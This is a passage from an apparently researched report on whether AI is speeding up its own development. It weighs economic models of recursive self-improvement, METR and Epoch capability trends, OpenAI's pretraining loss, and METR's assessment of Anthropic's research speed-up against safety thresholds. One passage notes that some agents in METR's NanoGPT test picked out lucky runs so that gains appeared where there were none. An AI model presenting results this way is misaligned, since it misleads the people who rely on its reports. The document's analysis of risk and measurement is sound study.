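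However, the 15% threshold is also uncertain, and it could be low enough to change the conclusion. Estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency at leading companies range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort still triples, *r* is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If it grows 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this changes the result without knowing how large that share is.

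Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a shorter note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe their calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. They say they are least certain about how much improvements in AI speed up software research, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Parker Whitfill also co-authored the estimates of *r* and the study of compute, so these studies are not independent of one another.

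Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of the software than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends when the parts AI can't improve start to limit overall progress.

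They also consider an acceleration limited to mathematics, programming and other work that is easy to check. It could still spread to fields such as medicine and law if, for instance, AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

A loop that fades in software might continue through hardware. According to Forethought, AI that improved chip designs and then chip factories could cause an intelligence explosion even if better software alone did not, though it would begin more gradually. AI companies already have a milder version of this loop, because better models bring in money that pays for more chips. Local opposition to data centres could slow the hardware loop further. It led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

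### Naam's estimate and the newer data

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that the loop is at 9% and needs to be at 15%, so it would have to be about 1.7 times stronger. Naam uses the same model but is more pessimistic, saying the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

A difference this large can come from how one treats research costs other than researchers' pay. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and computing makes up most of the rest. If researchers' productivity therefore counts for only a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in it raises total effort by about 1.6 times, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger. Starting from Kwa's twofold gain, it would have to be nearly eleven times stronger. So Naam's range is reasonable if experiments limit research as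 much as their cost suggests, but too pessimistic if researchers can easily replace experiments with thought, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

The most relevant evidence since Naam published the estimate on 27 September is METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that AI help with coding caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That figure measures results, so it already includes any time lost waiting for experiments and does not need to be cut to a third.

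If that gain came from the same 16 points of improvement, it was nearly 4% per point. The loop would have to be about four times stronger, slightly less than the bottom of Naam's range. The gap would be smaller if part of Anthropic's progress came from extra chips, because AI would then have sped up the software research by more than 1.8 times. It would be larger if Anthropic's models had improved by more than 16 points. The METR figure is very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the study and removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

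The newer data therefore support Naam's main conclusion that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they suggest that the figure of five to ten times was somewhat too high. They are harder to reconcile with Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration.

The most important question for the future is whether each gain in AI's ability speeds up research by more or less than the last. Naam expects each gain to help less. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points would not show this growth. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Chan and colleagues also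 think that the loop has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### What companies would need to measure

Measuring how much one extra point of AI ability increases research progress, with people and chips held constant, would do most to settle the dispute. A company could do this by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each group improves the company's software. Counting lines of code or asking people how productive they feel would not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this kind of experiment and a second one that would give teams random amounts of research labour and computing power. The second would show directly whether thinking can replace experiments. It would be expensive, but a company could reduce the cost by varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number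 of people.

Companies could also publish several figures without running any experiments. The most useful would be the growth rate of their software efficiency and the split of their research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. With these, outsiders could estimate *r* much better. Even a survey would help if it asked research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, because most of the data exist only inside the companies.

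One result above the threshold would not prove that an explosion had begun, because the effect could shrink with the next model. Companies would have to repeat the measurement for each new model and, as Ord recommends, report how long each cycle of the loop takes. If the gain per point stayed above the threshold across models while the cycles got shorter, that would be strong evidence of an explosion. If the gain fell with each model, Naam would probably be right.

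## What capability measurements show about the pace of progress

If AI were improving itself in a runaway loop, its abilities should be growing faster and faster, which people outside the AI companies can check. On the main tests, progress became two to three times faster around late 2024, when companies began to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. It then stayed at that pace until at least the summer of 2026. OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text, however, shows a sharp speed-up in early 2026, and people disagree about the cause.

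### One bend or a continuing curve

On a chart of AI's ability where each step up is a doubling, progress forms a straight line if it is exponential, as in Kurzweil's trends. If companies find a better method and then carry on as before, the line bends once and is straight again. An intelligence explosion would make the line steeper and steeper.

In the first year, a one-time increase in the pace of progress looks much like the start of continuing acceleration. The difference is whether the pace rises again afterward. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can still mean fast progress, since an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

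### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known chart of this kind is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at any task length. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which it reaches those levels.

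A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about one hour, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The 50% figure is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of roughly two hours, which was then GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

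The human times come from professionals who start each task without any background, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because a computer has to be able to score them.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. For models released since 2024, METR (2026) put the doubling time lower, at 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on a larger set introduced in January 2026. The horizon grows about threefold a year if it doubles every seven months, tenfold if it doubles every 109 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

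The doubling-time estimates of 109 and 89 days differ because the tasks changed, while the AI models stayed the same. On the new tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. This change alone can't explain the speed-up since 2024, which is too large, but the exact doubling time depends considerably on which tasks METR uses.

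### Running out of long tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Todd estimated the model's horizon at about 40 hours for 50% success and six hours for 80%, based on its score on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The 40-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set would take a person about 30 hours.

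Most of the tasks behind the original results had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would go from 16 hours to 160 hours in less than ten months. To test that, METR would need tasks that take a professional a month and have to pay several people to do each one.

A shortage of long tasks limits how high the results can go and also makes them less precise. *How to game the METR plot* notes that at one stage only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a score considerably. Most of those tasks were in computer security and machine learning, which companies deliberately train their models to do. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the error ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap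 substantially, although the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The chart is therefore good evidence about progress over several years but poor evidence about the last few months, when an explosion would first appear.

Even a sudden rise in time horizons might not come from self-improvement. Todd reports that many people expect such a rise eventually, because an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to finish a task of several weeks might also manage one of several months. A reader of Todd's essay replied that people don't develop like this, since learning to build a major feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to guide a large project for years.

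METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the original tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on coding.

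### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI does not depend on a single set of tasks. It combines dozens of benchmarks by giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, using this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. Epoch AI finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the size of a point.

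According to Epoch AI, the best capability score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best score among models without reasoning rose by six points a year. Epoch's scores can also be used to check whether the faster trend has been speeding up.

| Start | End | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4.5, February 2025 (137.6) | 11.4 | 5.8 |
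| o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The pace of progress was almost the same before and after GPT-5. If progress had kept accelerating, the later pace should have been clearly higher, so progress seems to have sped up once and then held steady. However, Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, which means the pace over those last ten months could have been anywhere from about 11 to 19 points a year, and a modest acceleration is still possible.

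These figures also help to answer Todd's question from the spring about whether Mythos had started a new trend. Todd thought it more likely that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI or had used an unusually large amount of computing power, and suggested watching whether the next big models beat the ECI trend. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, were each about two points below it. No model released by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, although the trend implied a best score of 164.5 by then. A shortfall of two points is within the normal scatter.

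Models released since then do not seem to have changed this finding. On 5 December, METR still described the ECI and its own index, the MCI, as showing no break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The overall trend can conceal changes at individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, because its reasoning models took it into the lead. Anthropic's models sped up about a year later. Epoch's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, at different times, but progress in the best overall score did not speed up twice.

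nostalgebraist concludes that Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training methods later, although others credit help from coding agents. Two separate bends are what one would expect from a method that spreads between companies. But a self-improvement loop would also begin inside a single company, so the timing alone cannot rule it out.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more formally, using four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each, including a straight line, separate lines for models with and without reasoning, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

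A flexible curve can fit past data well but predict poorly, so Epoch fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

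This result counts against a steady exponential trend since 2023. It does not exclude a continuing acceleration, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well on some measures. Epoch says it cannot determine the growth rate precisely. The ECI scores from the months after April favour a single bend, as the table shows, but they cover only a short period.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

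The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies improve reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is much harder to do for a task such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Epoch warns that progress on such tasks may not have sped up as much.

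### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*, and then goes through reinforcement learning. *Pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token in a text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 90% the loss would be 0.11.

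*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI that was kept out of their training. Pachocki released the figures because he wants AI companies to use loss in shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. The usual formulas relating loss to a model's size and data would have suggested a slowdown.

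This is the clearest sign of a new acceleration in any of the measurements, but loss is a very incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period the ECI rose by 27 points. Jared Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of that progress came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. Lorica (2026) gives the example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

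In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with the loss trend bending sharply while the ECI stayed on trend. According to Techkoll, METR has hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. If newer models gained less from this extra reasoning, that could offset some of the benefit of better pretraining and keep the overall trend close to a straight line.

A commenter called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the bend has an ordinary cause. OpenAI had reportedly spent two years failing to make its pretraining runs much bigger. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied its backlog of ideas and then used computing power that it had not been able to use well. The timing fits this explanation,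 and if it is right, loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog runs out. If AI research had instead entered a runaway, loss would keep falling at the new rate or faster. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

Part of the bend could also be measurement error. Toby Ord raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens. If nobody corrected for this, the change could have hidden some of the earlier improvement and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that an error explains the whole shape, and a sevenfold change would be large for a measurement error.

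### Counting discoveries

Another way to measure progress is to count what AI has discovered. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to study whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Several of the year's best-known results, including the AI solution of a Millennium Prize problem, came after the study, in the autumn.

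A sudden rush of discoveries could happen while AI's ability rose steadily, so it would not show that this ability had begun to grow faster. If many famous problems are of similar difficulty, AI would solve none of them for years, then solve a great many soon after it reached the level they require. The rush would be excellent evidence of how capable AI had become, but weaker evidence of how quickly it had improved.

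### Judgement and everyday research

METR's November update included tasks in which success is harder to define. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but thought much more work was needed to understand why. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this weakness would slow a self-improvement loop.

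*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap between the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work with their own models and those that people extrapolate from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

Part of this gap probably comes from the different kinds of task, and from comparing against people who knew nothing about a project in advance. If the ratio stayed at 33, or about five doublings, real work would be only 15 months behind the tests at METR's pace of one doubling every 89 days. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continued, the delay would grow, and the tests would be a poor guide to when AI can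 take over research. Four months at one company is too short a record to establish such a trend.

### Whether the bend comes from the scale

A more basic objection to all these charts is that ability has no natural unit. Every metre is the same length, but the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI equals the step from 150 to 160 only because the formula defines them as equal. Under the same formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A slightly different formula might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a straight line into a curve that keeps getting steeper.

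The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. Many new ones since 2024 focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do best. If these tests exaggerated the differences between reasoning models, the ECI could accelerate even if general ability did not. The steepness setting corrects for this only if the formula suits every benchmark.

Whether progress looks dramatic depends on how one draws the chart, even with METR's measure, which uses a real unit, the hour. On the larger task set, the 50% horizon rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. That gain is more than twice the total gain up to GPT-5 when counted in hours, but it amounts to less than two doublings, after nearly nine between 2022 and GPT-5. Neither hours nor doublings are obviously the right measure of how much more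 capable the model became.

METR also calculates horizons much as Epoch calculates ability, by fitting a similar curve to the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The short and long tasks come from different collections, and the change from one collection to another could also bend the trend line. The agreement between the ECI and METR's chart is therefore weaker evidence of a speed-up in 2024 than agreement between two fully independent measures would be.

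Some evidence does not depend on how much capability each point on the scale represents. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model without reasoning matched it until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. Rescaling the scores would not change that delay, because it would affect both models' scores in the same way. Benchmarks that favoured reasoning could still exaggerate the gap, and progress on WeirdML, which relies on one fixed type of test, did not accelerate.

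Revenue does have a natural unit. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Growth in the total would have sped up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's had, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, which made Anthropic a larger part of the total.

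These checks make it likely that progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024, since reasoning models reached the same scores months earlier and went on to solve problems that no previous model could. None of the checks confirms the exact ratio of 14 points a year to six. It is harder to tell whether the pace has risen again since 2024, because the answer depends much more on the scale.

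## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Anthropic's internal records suggest that its progress has sped up since late 2025, probably mainly because of AI. METR studied those records in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Buying more chips or hiring more people can also speed up progress, and neither would mean that AI had begun to improve itself. Anthropic has been increasing its chips, staff and use of AI at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

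### What METR measured at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited the team but did not pay it. Donations fund METR, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

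The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers both its released and unreleased models. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less trustworthy. METR settled on "around twice", but would not be surprised if the truth were nearer 1.3 or 3.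 All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's best models are beginning to approach the highest level the benchmarks can measure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out, and they helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Their absence from the public ECI trend may also be part of the reason it shows no second bend.

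Some specialists had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Chips, staff or AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. They think other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so AI may not have started it.

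But companies also need chips for experiments, and METR's finding about training does not rule those out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, because untested ideas are worth little. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

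software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If a company doubles both, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. If METR's 80% splits the same way, about 44% would come from the help that AI gives researchers directly.

Whether 80% or 44% is the better answer depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI set off the whole increase, even though extra chips contributed to it. The distinction matters for an explosion driven by software alone because a company can copy an AI researcher but not a chip, so the part of the gain that came from extra chips would stop growing once the company could get no more of them.

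METR reported that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose any removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

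Outsiders can partly check the change of pace against the released models' public benchmark scores, but they cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. The figure still deserves some weight as the opinion of informed people who saw the data. Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

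Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It added that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

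Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have gained from reporting a large speedup, but its published estimate was lower than METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

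The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, and it matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. The company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

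### From eight times the code to twice the research

Before METR's assessment, the most quoted evidence was the amount of code that AI writes. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code. With its help, the amount of code each contributor merged into the codebase per day rose to 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

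Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. The more useful quantity is *uplift*, which is how much more a researcher or a company gets done because of AI. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to calculate one from the other, in a note that some of his colleagues disagree with. Kwa supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. In the simplest economic model, uplift is then the square root of the increase in code:

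uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimate changes little if coding and thinking depend on each other more or less than this model assumes. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend less of their day coding, so AI would have to make them about 23 times faster at it for them to produce eight times as much code. The extra time for thinking would keep uplift at about 2.75. If code can instead replace most of the thinking, researchers would code nearly all day at only about four times their old speed, and uplift would be about 3.1.

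The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. People also ask AI for things they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as a web page showing a project's status. Correcting for length and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code reduces the estimated uplift to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

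A reader of Kwa's note reported that colleagues could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often as they always had. Where that is true, the amount of code written overstates progress, even if the code is useful and well written.

Uplift for researchers speeds up the company's progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need chips. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. At the end of June, Kwa thought the pace might double within a year or so. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic may have reached that point in a few months.

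### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Agents had overtaken people on this measure only in June. But an agent may achieve much less in an hour than a person does, and most of the growth was in coding, technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

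Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warned that its computing power had grown a great deal over the same period, so, as with Anthropic's acceleration, it is unclear how much of the increase AI caused. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical support, which is a more modest sign but easier to interpret. One team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. OpenAI found no sign that researchers were taking their questions to other people instead, and colleagues said agents were very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

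OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents finish a job with no human help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for inference (running finished models).

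A simple calculation shows how much a rise in the agents' success rate from 23% in March to 46% in October could speed up a researcher's work. Suppose that every task is the same length, that tasks the agents complete take none of the researcher's time, and that the researcher has to redo failed tasks from scratch. The researcher would then complete 1.3 times as many tasks as without AI at the March rate and about 1.85 times as many at the October rate. Checking the agents' work would reduce the gain, while partial successes would add to it. Longer tasks still needed a lot of human help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

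The success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so the rate may understate how much the agents have improved. It also leaves out work that nobody would yet give to an agent, which includes most decisions about what to study.

### Agents against a well-tuned program

METR (2026) tested what agents can do by themselves on a problem that experts have already worked on for a long time, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Although the problem is much smaller than training a leading model, contestants working on it invented Muon, a training method that is now widely used.

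By March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 running six agents to try to beat the record. For each agent, METR calculated the budget above which a person would get better results for the same money.

The results ranged from nothing to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, because the models had only picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, about 70% of which were good enough to keep. At the human rate, however, $3,000 buys an improvement of only a little over 1%. The agents quickly found the gains they could and then stopped making progress, while people kept finding more.

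Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up of Anthropic's small training program is a poor guide to how much AI could speed up NanoGPT, because people had already spent years removing NanoGPT's obvious inefficiencies. Leading companies' real training programs are probably more like NanoGPT in this respect.

METR tested agents working alone, and a researcher working with an agent may do much better than either would separately. METR thinks a better set-up would have made the agents cheaper, since experiments accounted for most of the cost, but it doubts that they would have made much more progress. The models it tested were older than the ones Anthropic was using in October.

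### Why people misjudge how much AI helps

The easiest way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to ask the people doing it, but they can be badly wrong. In its early-2025 trial, METR let 16 open-source developers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are far better, so the result is weak evidence of their effect, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's impressions of their own speed.

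METR had difficulty repeating the trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reports that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task took them. METR took the new data as a sign that newer models make developers faster, but not as a reliable measure of how much.

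The remaining evidence comes from surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ, since a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week saves a lot of time on something that may hardly matter. Respondents said AI made them three times as fast, but the median increase in value was between 1.4 and two times, depending on how the question was worded.

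Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR could examine the work of two of the seven people who gave at least two answers of ten times or more, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. The typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the trial measured a slowdown, though in different people. Few of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

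Surveys inside AI companies have similar faults. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Estimates from the first half of 2026 get smaller as they move from activity towards progress.

| What the estimate measures | Increase |
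|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own output | 4 times |
| Speed, in METR's survey of technical workers | 3 times |
| Anthropic researchers' total output, in Kwa's calculation | about 2.5 times |
| Value of work, in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic's overall progress, by its own account in April | well short of 2 times |

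### What a second measurement would have to show

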